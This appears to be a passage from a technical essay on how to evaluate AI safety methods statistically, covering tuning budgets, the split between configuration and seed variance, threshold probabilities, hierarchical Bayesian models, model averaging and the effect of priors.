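They applied it to nine tasks, including image recognition and text prediction. At every budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result. Versions of SGD did about 20% worse when the budget was small and 10% worse when it was large, although a well-tuned SGD gave the best result on some tasks. Tuning all four of Adam's settings worked poorly at small budgets but came within 2 to 3% of the simpler version at large ones. On the classification tasks, tuning fewer settings gave better average results up to a budget of 16. A method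 with more settings may therefore have a higher best score and still give most users worse results.

In the first step, the team fitted its distributions largely on the tasks it later used for the comparison, and it did not count that work in the tuning budget. So someone with an unusual task might need more trials than the curves suggest.

Teja S and colleagues also suggest summarising a curve by its average over budgets, with more weight on the smaller ones, when the budget is unknown. For budgets up to 20, weighting each budget k in proportion to 20 − k gives method A a score of 0.66. Method B scores higher, at 0.75, even though A is ahead at more than half of the budgets.

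### Users who stop bad runs early

Random search runs every trial to the end. *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) objects that real users stop bad runs early. If the learning rate is far too high, for example, training visibly goes wrong within minutes and the user starts again. Bad configurations then waste little time, so random search exaggerates how much a method suffers from having many of them.

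Suppose a developer tuning method A can recognise a bad configuration after a tenth of a full run. With a budget of three full runs, the developer could then start 20 configurations and still complete a good one if one appeared. Method A's expected score would be 0.88, compared with 0.55 for three complete random trials and 0.75 for method B.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing random search with Hyperband, an algorithm that runs many configurations briefly, drops the worst, and uses the time saved to run the rest for longer. In a small study, they asked people to find the best of ten learning rates for an image classifier, letting them stop or pause any run. The participants' progress was closer to Hyperband's than to random search's. When the team used Hyperband to compare seven optimizers, it found no clear winner. SGD was competitive on two standard image tasks, while Adam and its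 relatives were generally better on more complex tasks. This partly contradicts the results of Teja S and colleagues, and it suggests that some of SGD's disadvantage came from running poor configurations to completion.

The objection is weaker for many safety methods, because stopping early helps only if an early measurement predicts the final one. Diverging training is obvious straight away, but a defence such as RepNoise can look excellent until somebody fine-tunes the finished model on harmful data. To find out that a configuration is bad, the developer has to finish the defence training and run the attack. That takes nearly as much work as a full trial, so random search is a fairer model of tuning in that case.

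### The choice of search range

A tuning curve depends on the range of configurations searched. With ten configurations in its range, method A's curve passes B's at the tenth trial. Adding ten bad configurations delays this to the twentieth trial, while removing five bad ones from the original ten brings it forward to the fifth. If the range leaves out the good configuration, A's curve never passes B's.

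A careful researcher could reach different conclusions about whether SGD is better than Adam depending on which settings they tune. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) first reproduced a well-known experiment in which an image classifier trained with SGD was more accurate than one trained with Adam. That experiment searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Cooper and colleagues also searched over Adam's ε, a small number used to avoid division by zero, all the optimizers were about equally accurate.

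Statistical tests gave no protection, because they measure variation within a search and cannot account for searches that nobody ran. Cooper and colleagues call this problem hyperparameter deception. They imagine a demon that can choose any search ranges and seeds, and can delete unfavourable results before showing the rest to a researcher. The demon represents the worst case of choices that people normally make by habit or accident. A procedure is safe if, within a given computing budget, the demon cannot produce two sets of results that would lead the researcher to contradictory conclusions. The team proved that a modified random search meets this standard. The proof guarantees that the conclusions are consistent, but not that they identify the better method.

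A comparison can still be unfair when every method gets the same tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues note that people have had years to learn good ranges for popular methods, and that this head start is hard to measure. In a safety paper, the inventors of a new defence may know from months of work where its good settings lie, but search the older methods over whatever range is convenient. Giving each method ten trials would then look fair but still favour the new defence.

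### How settings compare with seeds

Researchers with a limited budget must choose between testing more configurations and running more seeds. The largest body of evidence comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026). They used ten algorithms to train programs that control simulated robots or play video games, learning only from recorded behaviour. Some of the algorithms imitate the recordings, and others use offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards. The study covered 114 datasets and tested up to about 200 configurations of each algorithm on each dataset.

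In 92% of 731 such pairings, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Removing outlying configurations lowered the figure to 83%. Testing many seeds in one or two configurations therefore does not address the larger source of uncertainty. Among the best quarter of configurations, though, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so once a developer has found a good region, the choice of configuration within it matters about as much as the seed.

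These percentages depend on the ranges searched, since a wider range includes more settings that fail badly. The team also measured the effect of seeds in only one strong configuration per pairing, where training may be unusually stable. But results for RepNoise, a safety method, changed as much with a new seed as with almost any change of setting, so tests of similar defences need to vary both.

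For the robot tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A budget large enough to find a good configuration may therefore be too small to show which method is best. On the video games, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, but scores kept rising.

Omi and colleagues also looked at users who can run only one trial. To find better defaults, they took the median value of each setting among the best tenth of configurations on some tasks, then tested those values on held-out tasks. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the source of the recordings, the average score (leaving out the top and bottom quarters) was 0.47 with a software library's default settings, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. Publishing good defaults can apparently give half the improvement of full tuning,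 so a method's score at k = 1 depends partly on how carefully its inventors chose them.

### One configuration for every environment

Some users cannot tune separately for each task. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, require an algorithm to use a single configuration in all environments, which are the simulated worlds in which it learns. They run every configuration a few times in each environment, then convert each score to the share of all recorded scores in that environment that it beats, so that easy and hard environments count equally. They select the configuration with the highest average and measure its performance with many new runs.

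The team compared four algorithms in six small environments, with 250 runs of everything to establish the true order. Simulated papers that tuned for each environment separately, with three runs per configuration, got the order wrong between 7% and 54% of the time, depending on the environment. Even 30 runs left an error rate of 22% in one of them. With a single configuration and three runs for tuning, all 10,000 simulated papers found the correct overall order. (Part of the advantage is that an average over six environments is easier to rank than any one of them.)

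One algorithm looked reliable when tuned separately for each of the six environments, but with a single configuration for all six it did worse than random behaviour in two of them. Tuning on two environments and using the same configuration in the other four without further tuning gave very unstable rankings. None of the five algorithms that Patterson and colleagues tested, including one from a larger experiment, performed well.

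A company that lets customers fine-tune its model will probably set one penalty strength λ for everybody, whatever their data. If researchers tune λ separately for each dataset and report the best results, those results don't show how well the method would work with one shared λ. A fairer test would choose one λ across many datasets, then test the method again at that λ with new seeds on each dataset.

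### Where the measure fits a safety method

The expected best of k is the right measure for a developer who controls the settings, can test each trial for the harm, and will keep the chosen configuration. A developer who filters a chatbot's answers often meets these conditions. They can try 20 thresholds against a large set of known harmful requests and deploy the best one.

Whether the seed counts as a setting depends on whether the developer releases a trained model or a recipe. Someone who will release one model can change the seed at every trial and keep a model that comes out well by chance. If a third of RepNoise's seeds worked, five attempts would produce at least one good model 87% of the time. The developer would have to attack each model repeatedly, because a single attack can fail by chance. A researcher who publishes a recipe cannot pass on that luck, so other users will need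 their own budget of trials.

Running more tuning trials does not help if a customer or an attacker later changes the configuration. If a customer's fine-tuning moves the system to one of method A's ten configurations at random, the expected score returns to 0.455, however many trials the developer ran.

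## How good is a method on average over the settings it might meet?

A company that sells fine-tuning cannot fix this by tuning, because each customer will bring a different dataset and learning rate. It needs the average score over the configurations that customers are likely to produce. For method A this was a sum over ten configurations. Learning rates and penalty strengths vary continuously, so for most real methods the sum becomes an integral over the family:

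average score = ∫ S(c) · p(c) dc

As before, S(c) is the score in configuration c. The weights p(c) now form a probability density, called the prior over configurations. The choice of prior can change which method has the higher average. Method A overtakes method B if A's one good configuration gets more than 64% of the weight, perhaps because most customers use it. Justifying the weights is a hard problem of its own, but we assume for now that the company has good records of what its customers do.

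### Averages and severe failures

Suppose method C scores 80 out of 100 in every configuration. Method D scores 95 in configurations that account for 90% of the weight and 30 in the rest. Method D has the higher average, 88.5 against 80. But if the company considers any score below 60 unsafe, method C is always acceptable and method D fails for one customer in ten.

The threshold probability measures this directly. It is the share of the prior's weight on configurations that reach a required score t:

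P(S ≥ t) = ∫ 1[S(c) ≥ t] · p(c) dc

The bracket equals 1 when the configuration reaches t and 0 otherwise. With t = 60, the threshold probability is 100% for method C and 90% for method D.

An average counts every lost point equally, so a fall from 95 to 90 matters as much as a fall from 35 to 30. This is reasonable if harm grows in proportion to the number of bad answers, as it might for rude replies, but less so if a model below the threshold makes a new kind of harm possible, such as reliable help with a weapon. Suppose each point below 100 causes one unit of harm, and any configuration below the threshold causes K more units. The expected harm is then 20 for method C and 11.5 + 0.1K for method D. Method D is worse if K exceeds 85, so for severe failures the probability of falling below the threshold matters more than the average.

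The threshold probability ignores the size of a failure, since scores of 59 and 5 both count as failing. It also draws a sharp line between scores that hardly differ. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make this point in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, about a danger threshold of 25% on a test of a model's abilities. Few people would think 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. It therefore makes sense to report the threshold probability alongside the average.

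Averages can hide large differences in practice too. Safety tests often use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with 12 versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. Under a rule that allows at most 25%, DeepSeek V3 would pass with some versions and fail with others. Much of the variation came from small wording changes that kept the structure of the instructions the same.

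Researchers can also compare two methods by how often one beats the other. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) recommend declaring a method better only if it is likely enough to outperform the other in a single run. Method A beats method B in just 10% of configurations, so it would not qualify. However, method D beats method C in 90% of them, so this criterion can favour D despite its rare, severe failures.

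A mean over seeds can also hide failures. Against the strongest attack in its seed tests, RepNoise either worked or failed completely depending on the seed, so the mean described none of the models. If each user will train one model from a published recipe, the threshold probability should be the probability that a single trained model meets the threshold, with the seed drawn at random along with the other settings.

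### Dividing the runs between configurations and seeds

A team can't test every configuration in a continuous family, but if it draws configurations at random from p(c), the mean of their scores is an unbiased estimate of the average score. The estimate's accuracy depends on how the team divides its runs between testing new configurations and rerunning old ones with new seeds.

Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the true scores across configurations, and σ_s the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration. If the team tests N configurations with R runs each, then

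standard error = √( σ_c²/N + σ_s²/(N·R) )

Repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose σ_c is 15 points and σ_s is 5. This value of σ_s is realistic. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated an automated jailbreak test on six models, with five seeds and 100 prompts each time, and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points. Those seeds affected only the attack and the generation of answers, so retraining the models could have added variation. The table shows four ways to allocate 60 runs.

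| Design | True standard error | Standard error if the team treats all runs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 configurations, 1 run each | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 configurations, 2 runs each | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 configurations, 5 runs each | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 configuration, 60 runs | 15.0 | 0.6 |

Running sixty configurations once each gives less than half the error of running twelve configurations five times each. The last column shows the effect of ignoring that repeated runs share a configuration. A team that did this would overstate its precision by a factor of more than two with twelve configurations, and by a factor of more than 20 with one.

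Repeat runs are worthwhile if they take much less time than setting up new configurations. For example, each new configuration of a defence may need long training, while each attack on the trained model takes only minutes. If the standard deviation is 15 between configurations and 5 between runs of the same configuration, two runs per configuration are better than one only if setting up a configuration takes more than 18 times as long as a run.

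A design with no repeats, such as RepNoise's single runs, can't separate variation between configurations from seed noise. This hardly affects the average, but it distorts the threshold probability, because noise pushes some good configurations below the threshold. Repeating only a few configurations solves this and takes little extra compute. If a team tests 50 configurations and runs 10 of them a second time, the standard error rises only to 2.2, and the ten pairs give a direct estimate of the seed noise.

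The bootstrap needs a similar adjustment when some configurations have repeats. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which covers tests of AI agents that operate computers, warns that resampling only the repeated runs greatly understates uncertainty. It proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the test scenarios, then the configurations within each scenario, then the runs within each configuration. For the designs in the table, a team would resample the configurations, then the runs within each.

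Most experiments have more than two sources of variation, and the same reasoning applies to all of them. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several, including the choice of data, the initial weights and the tuning of the settings, on five machine-learning tasks. Ideally, a team would repeat everything for each measurement, including the tuning, but this takes a lot of computation. They found that a team that tunes only once can get closer to the ideal estimate by randomising more of the other sources, with 1/51 of the computation the ideal requires. Randomising helps because runs that share an arbitrary choice also share any error it causes, and averaging those runs doesn't remove that error.

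Bouthillier and colleagues found that repeating the whole tuning process changed the result about as much, on average, as changing the initial weights. They were comparing the winners of 200-trial searches, which are all likely to be good. Omi and colleagues compared all the configurations in their search and found much more variation between configurations than between seeds. A value of σ_c measured among well-tuned configurations will therefore be far too small for customers who don't tune.

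Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the standard-error formula to test items, prompt wordings, judges and repeats. Each source has its own variance, which the formula divides by the number of different values in the average. In shortened form,

variance of the mean = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×judge/(N·M) + … + σ²_repeat/(N·V·M·R)

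for N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats. The item×judge term covers disagreements about particular answers, as opposed to one judge being stricter overall. A small pilot study gives estimates of the variances, and the formula then predicts the precision of any larger design.

Messing tried this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 answers from four models, scored by three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Repeats contributed less than 0.5%. Compared with one wording and one judge, three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many judgments as the simplest design and reduce the error by only another 5%. Three judges are too few to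 show reliably how much judges vary in general, but when Messing left out each judge in turn, the judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance.

Messing also cautions against averaging over changes that alter what a test measures, and the same applies to safety methods. If an average counts RepNoise models that produce gibberish as harmless, it mixes safe models with broken ones.

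### Sixty configurations without a failure

Sometimes a team tests 60 random configurations and none of them fails. The share of failures in the sample is then zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that failures are impossible. Let q be the share of the prior's weight on configurations that fail. The probability of missing them all in n independent draws is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that still has at least a 5% chance of giving a clean result is

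q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 4.9% for n = 60. With 95% confidence, then, up to about 5% of the prior's weight could lie on failing configurations. A convenient approximation is 3/n. If the company has 10,000 customers whose configurations follow p(c), a clean test is compatible with almost 500 of them having an unsafe model.

The team would need 299 configurations without a failure to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure among the 60 raises the upper bound to 7.7%.

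Only different configurations count towards n. Testing twelve configurations five times each can also give 60 clean runs, but the bound is then 22%, because the team has drawn only twelve configurations from the prior.

The bound assumes that a failing configuration always fails when the team tests it. If bad configurations show the problem in only half of their runs, then after 60 clean single runs, up to 9.7% of the weight could still be on them. Repeating runs of each configuration helps in this case, but if the test cannot detect the failure at all, no number of clean runs gives a bound. The configurations must also be drawn from p(c). A team that tests 60 configurations close to the published one learns little about those further away.

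The calculation uses only whether each configuration failed, so it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 60, sixty scores between 90 and 95 give the same bound as sixty scores just above 60, although the second set is much more worrying. Using the actual scores requires assumptions about their distribution.

### Predicting a configuration nobody has tried

A hierarchical model is a statistical model with a separate layer for each source of variation. For a safety method tested on n prompts, with y safe answers in run r of configuration c, a simple version is

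y_cr ~ Binomial(n, θ_cr)

logit(θ_cr) = μ + a_c + b_cr

a_c ~ Normal(0, σ_c)

b_cr ~ Normal(0, σ_s)

Here θ_cr is the true rate of safe answers in that run, and logit(θ) = log(θ/(1 − θ)) converts it to log-odds, which keeps predicted rates between 0 and 1. The term μ is the overall level, a_c is the effect of the configuration, and b_cr is the effect of the seed. The standard deviations σ_c and σ_s are now in log-odds. In a Bayesian analysis, the team also gives μ, σ_c and σ_s prior distributions, then updates them with the data to get posterior distributions.

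HiBayES provides software for hierarchical models like this. Luettgau and colleagues use it to measure abilities, with layers for subject areas, sub-areas and test questions. Configurations and seeds can replace those layers, but the published examples don't test this adaptation.

To predict the result in a new configuration, the software draws values of μ, σ_c and σ_s from the posterior. It then draws a new configuration effect and a new seed effect from the corresponding normal distributions and calculates θ. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of likely results. The share of draws that reach the threshold estimates the threshold probability.

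This distribution is much wider than the uncertainty about the average. Suppose 60 configurations, run once each, have a mean score of 65, with the earlier standard deviations of 15 and 5 points (in points instead of log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple). The 95% interval is about 61 to 69 for the average score, but about 35 to 95 for the true score of one new configuration. About 16% of new configurations would have true scores below 50. A paper that printed only "65 ± 4" would mislead customers about what to expect.

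The model also improves the estimates for configurations that the team has tested. It moves each one towards the overall mean, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. With normal distributions and R runs per configuration, the estimate is

overall mean + w · (observed score − overall mean), where w = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_s²/R)

If the standard deviation is 15 points across configurations and 5 points across seeds, w is 0.9 for a single run. A configuration that scored 95 when the overall mean was 65 would get an estimate of 92. If the seed noise were also 15 points, w would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 80. Shrinkage corrects the winner's curse that Hu and Tang measured, because on average it lowers the top candidate's score by exactly the amount in their formula.

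Partial pooling also deals with uneven testing. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. A plain mean over all of a laboratory's runs likewise gives the most weight to the configurations the researchers tested most. In the Claude example, the hierarchical estimate was halfway between the coding and reasoning scores. Counting each subject equally is also a choice of weights, and it would be the wrong one for somebody who uses the model only for coding.

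*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler ways to calculate uncertainty. Methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted a lot with the amount of data. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. All the tests measured ability, so they don't directly show how well such models predict safety in a new configuration.

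The predictions depend on the priors. In several of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation between groups a prior that puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 in log-odds. When success rates are near 50%, 0.2 is about 5 percentage points. Anyone who copied this prior into a study of safety methods would be assuming that configurations hardly differ, and with little data the model would understate the risk of a bad configuration. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting the model, to check that they look reasonable, and a team that knew about RepNoise would notice the problem at this step.

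Predictions about rare failures also depend on the shape of the assumed distribution. A normal distribution with method A's mean and standard deviation would put 49% of configurations below 0.45, but the true figure is 90%. Luettgau and colleagues had a similar problem with a benchmark for AI agents, where models tended to either pass all ten attempts at a task or fail all ten. A statistical model that allows success rates to cluster near 0 and 1 fitted their data better. RepNoise's seed results suggest that some safety scores also split between success and complete failure.

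The model above treats the configurations as interchangeable draws from p(c) and does not use their actual settings. For example, if the score changes smoothly with the learning rate, a team could model that relationship and predict scores at untried learning rates more precisely.

### Averaging over hypotheses

A team that fits one statistical model and then trusts its predictions ignores the possibility that another model is right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999), argue that this common practice leads to overconfident conclusions and riskier decisions than people realise. Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several models M about a quantity Q, given data D:

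P(Q | D) = Σ P(Q | M, D) · P(M | D)

Each weight is the probability that the model is right, which comes from Bayes' theorem. In the form given in Stata's *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging*,

P(M | D) = P(D | M) · P(M) / Σ P(D | M*) · P(M*)

where P(M) is the prior probability of the model and the sum runs over all the models M* under consideration.

Suppose a developer has applied an unlearning method and wants to know whether it removed some dangerous knowledge or only hid it. If the knowledge is gone, each new type of fine-tuning attack has a 5% chance of bringing it back. If it is only hidden, the chance is 60%. The developer considers both hypotheses equally likely and tries two attacks, which both fail. The probability of this result is 0.95² = 0.90 under the first hypothesis and 0.40² = 0.16 under the second. The posterior probability that the knowledge is gone is therefore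 0.90/(0.90 + 0.16), or 85%, and the chance that a third attack succeeds is

0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 60% ≈ 13%

A developer who picked the more probable hypothesis and forgot the other would have said 5%.

The answer depends on the prior probabilities. If experience with earlier unlearning methods had led the developer to give "gone" a prior probability of 20%, the same two failed attacks would leave a 28% chance that the third succeeds. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) warns that model weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, much more than the estimates within any one model are.

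Model averaging and the average score both use weighted sums, but configurations can't be weighted by how probable the data make them, as models can. The hypotheses in the unlearning example are claims about the world, one of which is false, whereas a penalty strength of 0.1 is a setting that can't be true or false. *Bayesian Model Averaging and some applications* describes ordinary model selection as proceeding on the assumption that the chosen model "actually generated the data". A developer testing a configuration has no such assumption to make, because they set the configuration that produced the data.

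Suppose somebody weights Method A's ten configurations by how probable each one makes a perfect result on 20 harmful prompts. The good configuration has a 36% chance of a perfect result, while each of the others has about one chance in 90 million. Almost all the weight goes to the good configuration, so the "average" comes out at 0.95, which is just the best configuration's score. The calculation correctly identifies which configuration produced a perfect result, but it doesn't measure how well protected a customer will be.

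Bayes' theorem does have two proper uses here. How customers choose their learning rates is a fact about the world, and a company can update its beliefs about it from usage records. This changes p(c), but the evidence is about what customers do and not about which configurations score well. The score in an untested configuration is also an unknown fact, and different models may predict it differently. Both kinds of averaging can then appear in one formula:

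expected average score = ∫ [ Σ E(S(c) | M, D) · P(M | D) ] · p(c) dc

The sum inside the brackets averages over hypotheses about how the method behaves, and the integral averages over the configurations that the method will meet. Test results change the weights on the hypotheses but not the weights on the configurations.

### MacKay's Occam factor

Bayesian statistics has a built-in penalty for hypotheses that need fine tuning, which looks a lot like the penalty that an average score gives to a luckily tuned method. The physicist David MacKay explained it through the term P(D | M). If a hypothesis has an adjustable parameter w, this probability is itself an average over all the values that w might have:

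P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) · P(w | M) dw

When the data fit well only near one value ŵ, and the prior for w is roughly flat, the integral is approximately

P(D | ŵ, M) × (width of the range that fits) / (width of the prior range)

MacKay called the fraction the Occam factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. If w could be anything from 0 to 10 but fits the data only between 3.0 and 3.1, the Occam factor is 0.1/10 = 0.01. To be equally credible, this hypothesis would have to fit the data 100 times better at its best value than a rival with nothing to adjust.

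Averaging a method's score over a range of settings penalizes a method that works in only a small part of that range. If a method scores 1 in 1% of the range and 0 everywhere else, its average is 0.01. Doubling the range by adding settings where the method fails would halve that average, so anyone who reports an average has to justify the range they used.

The parallel breaks down because a finely tuned hypothesis can overcome its penalty with enough evidence. Seven observations that are each twice as probable under its best value as under the rival outweigh a factor of 100, since 2⁷ = 128. A safety score, however, can't exceed 1, so success in 1% of the range can add at most 0.01 to the average.

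The more important difference is in what the penalty for needing an exact value means. An explanation of some data is suspicious if it works only for one exact value of an unknown quantity, because we have no reason to expect the quantity to have that value. But a developer can set a method's parameter to the value that works, so needing an exact value isn't necessarily a flaw in the method. The penalty is fair to the extent that somebody else controls the setting, that it drifts during use, or that the developer can't tell which value works.

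### When every model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging makes sense if one of the models is true or close to true. People usually hope that if all the models are wrong, the weights will still settle on the least bad one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple case in which this doesn't happen.

They generated artificial data by tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1 and y was random noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. The best prediction of y was therefore zero for every x, which is a flat line. The candidate models were polynomials of increasing degree, from a flat line up to degree 50. All of them assumed that the noise had the same size everywhere, which was false because half of the points had no noise. The flat line was still the best model in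 the set.

The noiseless points distorted the averaging, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. With 100 points, the averaged prediction was a wavy curve that followed the noise. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, more data at first made the predictions worse, as the weights moved to more and more complex models. When they removed the noiseless points, ordinary Bayesian averaging worked very well. With those points included, standard alternatives such as cross-validation, which tests each model on data left out of the fitting, also had serious problems.

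This happens because a model gets more weight when it assigns the data higher probability, and a mixture of wrong models can do this better than any single model in the set. The mixture may then assign probabilities well and still predict y itself poorly.

Their remedy is to make the data count for less. They raise the likelihood to a power η, which they call the learning rate (it has nothing to do with the learning rate in training):

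posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by going through the data in order and checking how well the earlier points predict the later ones. It chose about 0.4 in the polynomial example, and the predictions became good again. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did hardly worse than the ordinary method. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian inference did not work.

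With η = 0.5, the unlearning example would give a 70% probability that the knowledge is gone, down from 85%, and a 21% chance that a third attack succeeds, up from 13%. A developer might prefer these more cautious estimates if the two failed attacks were variations of one idea, since such failures are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to find out whether real data cause the same trouble. Safety data have some of the same features. In Messing's sample from AILuminate, 94% of the answers were safe, and most of them were easy to judge. RepNoise's scores barely changed with the seed under one attack but varied enormously under another, whereas the simple hierarchical model above assumes that seed noise is constant on the log-odds scale. Nobody has shown that uneven noise would make such a model fail as the polynomials did, but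 its predictions need checking.

The team can check a hierarchical model against the sampled configurations. The mean score of random draws from p(c) is unbiased whatever the distribution of scores, and the no-failure bound also holds for any distribution. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of single runs will fall below the threshold, but 6 of the 60 runs do. If the prediction were right, a count that high would occur in only about one in 800 such experiments, so the team should trust the count and change the model.

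## Where should the weights on the settings come from?

The company in the last section could estimate p(c) because it had good records of what its customers do. Most people who evaluate a safety method have no such records. They could give every configuration equal weight, but "equal" can mean several things.

### Equal weights depend on the scale

Suppose the family covers learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, and a method works only from 0.00001 to 0.0001. If every learning rate has equal weight, the working range gets 9% of the total. But engineers usually think about learning rates in factors of ten. Equal weight on the logarithm gives each factor of ten the same share, so the working range gets a third of the weight because it covers one of the family's three factors of ten.

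Both calculations are correct. If u = log x has a constant density, then the density of x is

p(x) = p(u) · |du/dx| ∝ 1/x

which is far from constant. A person who claims to know nothing about the learning rate and a person who claims to know nothing about its logarithm therefore hold different beliefs. The limits of the family matter too:

| Family of learning rates | Working share, equal weight on the rate | Working share, equal weight on the logarithm |
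|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 0.001 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 0.0000001 to 0.001 | 9% | 25% |

With equal weight on the rate, the result depends almost entirely on the upper limit. Equal weight on the logarithm is usually better for a setting that spans several factors of ten, because a mistake about the limits affects the result less. It still needs limits, since equal weights over an infinite range can't add up to 1.

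The disagreement between the two scales grows with the number of settings. Suppose a method has five independent settings, each with a range spanning three factors of ten, and works only when every setting is within one particular factor of ten. The share of configurations that work is then 0.4% on the logarithmic scale and 0.0006% on the ordinary one, which differ by a factor of about 700.

Studies choose these weights without much comment. Momentum, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how far an optimizer keeps moving in its previous direction. Teja S and colleagues spread the weight for SGD's momentum evenly over the whole range, so only a tenth of it lay above 0.9. Adam has two similar settings, and its inventors advised values close to 1. For these settings, the team spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the distance from 1, letting that distance range from 0.00001 to 0.1, so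 all the weight lay above 0.9.

A list of options has no scale, but equal weights still depend on how finely someone has divided the list. In the earlier TAR example, most of the 28 attacks were variations on one dataset, and only the two that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning raised accuracy, from 25% to 65%. Mean accuracy is 28% if every attack gets equal weight, and 45% if parameter-efficient fine-tuning gets half the weight and the other attacks share the rest.

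### What makes economies grow?

Such choices can affect a whole field's conclusions, as economists have seen in studying why some countries grow faster than others. They run regressions that predict a country's growth rate from its other characteristics. Theory doesn't settle which characteristics to include, and a variable that looks important alongside some variables may look irrelevant alongside others. The set of accompanying variables therefore acts much like a configuration.

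Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, tested 59 variables from earlier studies. He put each one into 30,856 regressions, alongside three fixed variables and every possible trio of the remaining 58. The number of variables that "matter" depends on how one combines the regressions:

| Rule | Variables that pass, out of 59 |
|---|---|
| The variable is significant, with the same sign, in every regression | 1 |
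| At least 95% of the averaged distribution lies on one side of zero, with more weight on regressions that fit better | 21 |
| The same, with equal weights | 16 |

(The 16 comes from his table of results, where six variables drop out and one comes in. His text mentions only four that drop out.)

The rule in the first row, the extreme bounds test, can be very harsh because a variable passes or fails on its worst case. A country's income in 1960, which Sala-i-Martin tested separately, was significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions and still failed.

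Weighting by fit can be misleading in the other direction. The number of revolutions and coups was significant in fewer than 3% of the regressions that included it, yet the weighted average put 99.5% of the distribution on one side of zero, compared with 70% under equal weights. A few well-fitting regressions had almost all the weight. Sala-i-Martin warns that a regression can fit well for a bad reason, for example because growth affects the explanatory variable and not the reverse, and he thinks equal weights could be better in that case.

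Bayesian model averaging requires economists to state their prior openly. With 41 candidate variables, there are 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion, possible regressions. In *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, Steel and Ley (1999) found broad support for Sala-i-Martin's view that some variables matter. They later tested how far such results depend on the prior by applying eight common priors to the same data on 72 countries, in *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging* (Ley and Steel, 2008).

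One standard choice gives every regression equal weight. This puts most of the total weight on regressions with about half the variables, because there are far more ways to choose 20 variables out of 41 than to choose five. It is equivalent to tossing a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, so the number of variables has a mean of 20.5 and a standard deviation of only 3.2. Anyone who uses this prior is nearly certain, before seeing any data, that between 14 and 27 of the variables matter.

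The priors differ in the expected number of variables, m, and in a number g that controls how large an effect each variable might have. A smaller g allows a wider range of effects, so each extra variable costs more, as with MacKay's Occam factor. By Ley and Steel's formulas, adding a variable that doesn't improve the fit multiplies a regression's odds by roughly

√g · m / (41 − m)

The table gives this factor for four of the eight priors, along with the resulting probability that the size of the labour force belongs in the regression.

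| Expected number of variables (m) | g | Factor for a useless extra variable | Probability for labour force size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/72 | 0.024 | 4% |
| 20.5 | 1/41² | 0.024 | 5% |
| 7 | 1/41² | 0.005 | 1% |
| 20.5 | 1/72 | 0.12 | 95% |

So with the same data, labour force size can look almost certainly irrelevant or almost certainly relevant, depending on the prior. Two earlier studies had used priors equivalent to those in the top two rows and got similar results. Ley and Steel call the agreement "a fluke". One study expected fewer variables and the other penalised each one more heavily, and these differences happened to cancel. Agreement between two priors is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless they differ in a way that affects the answer.

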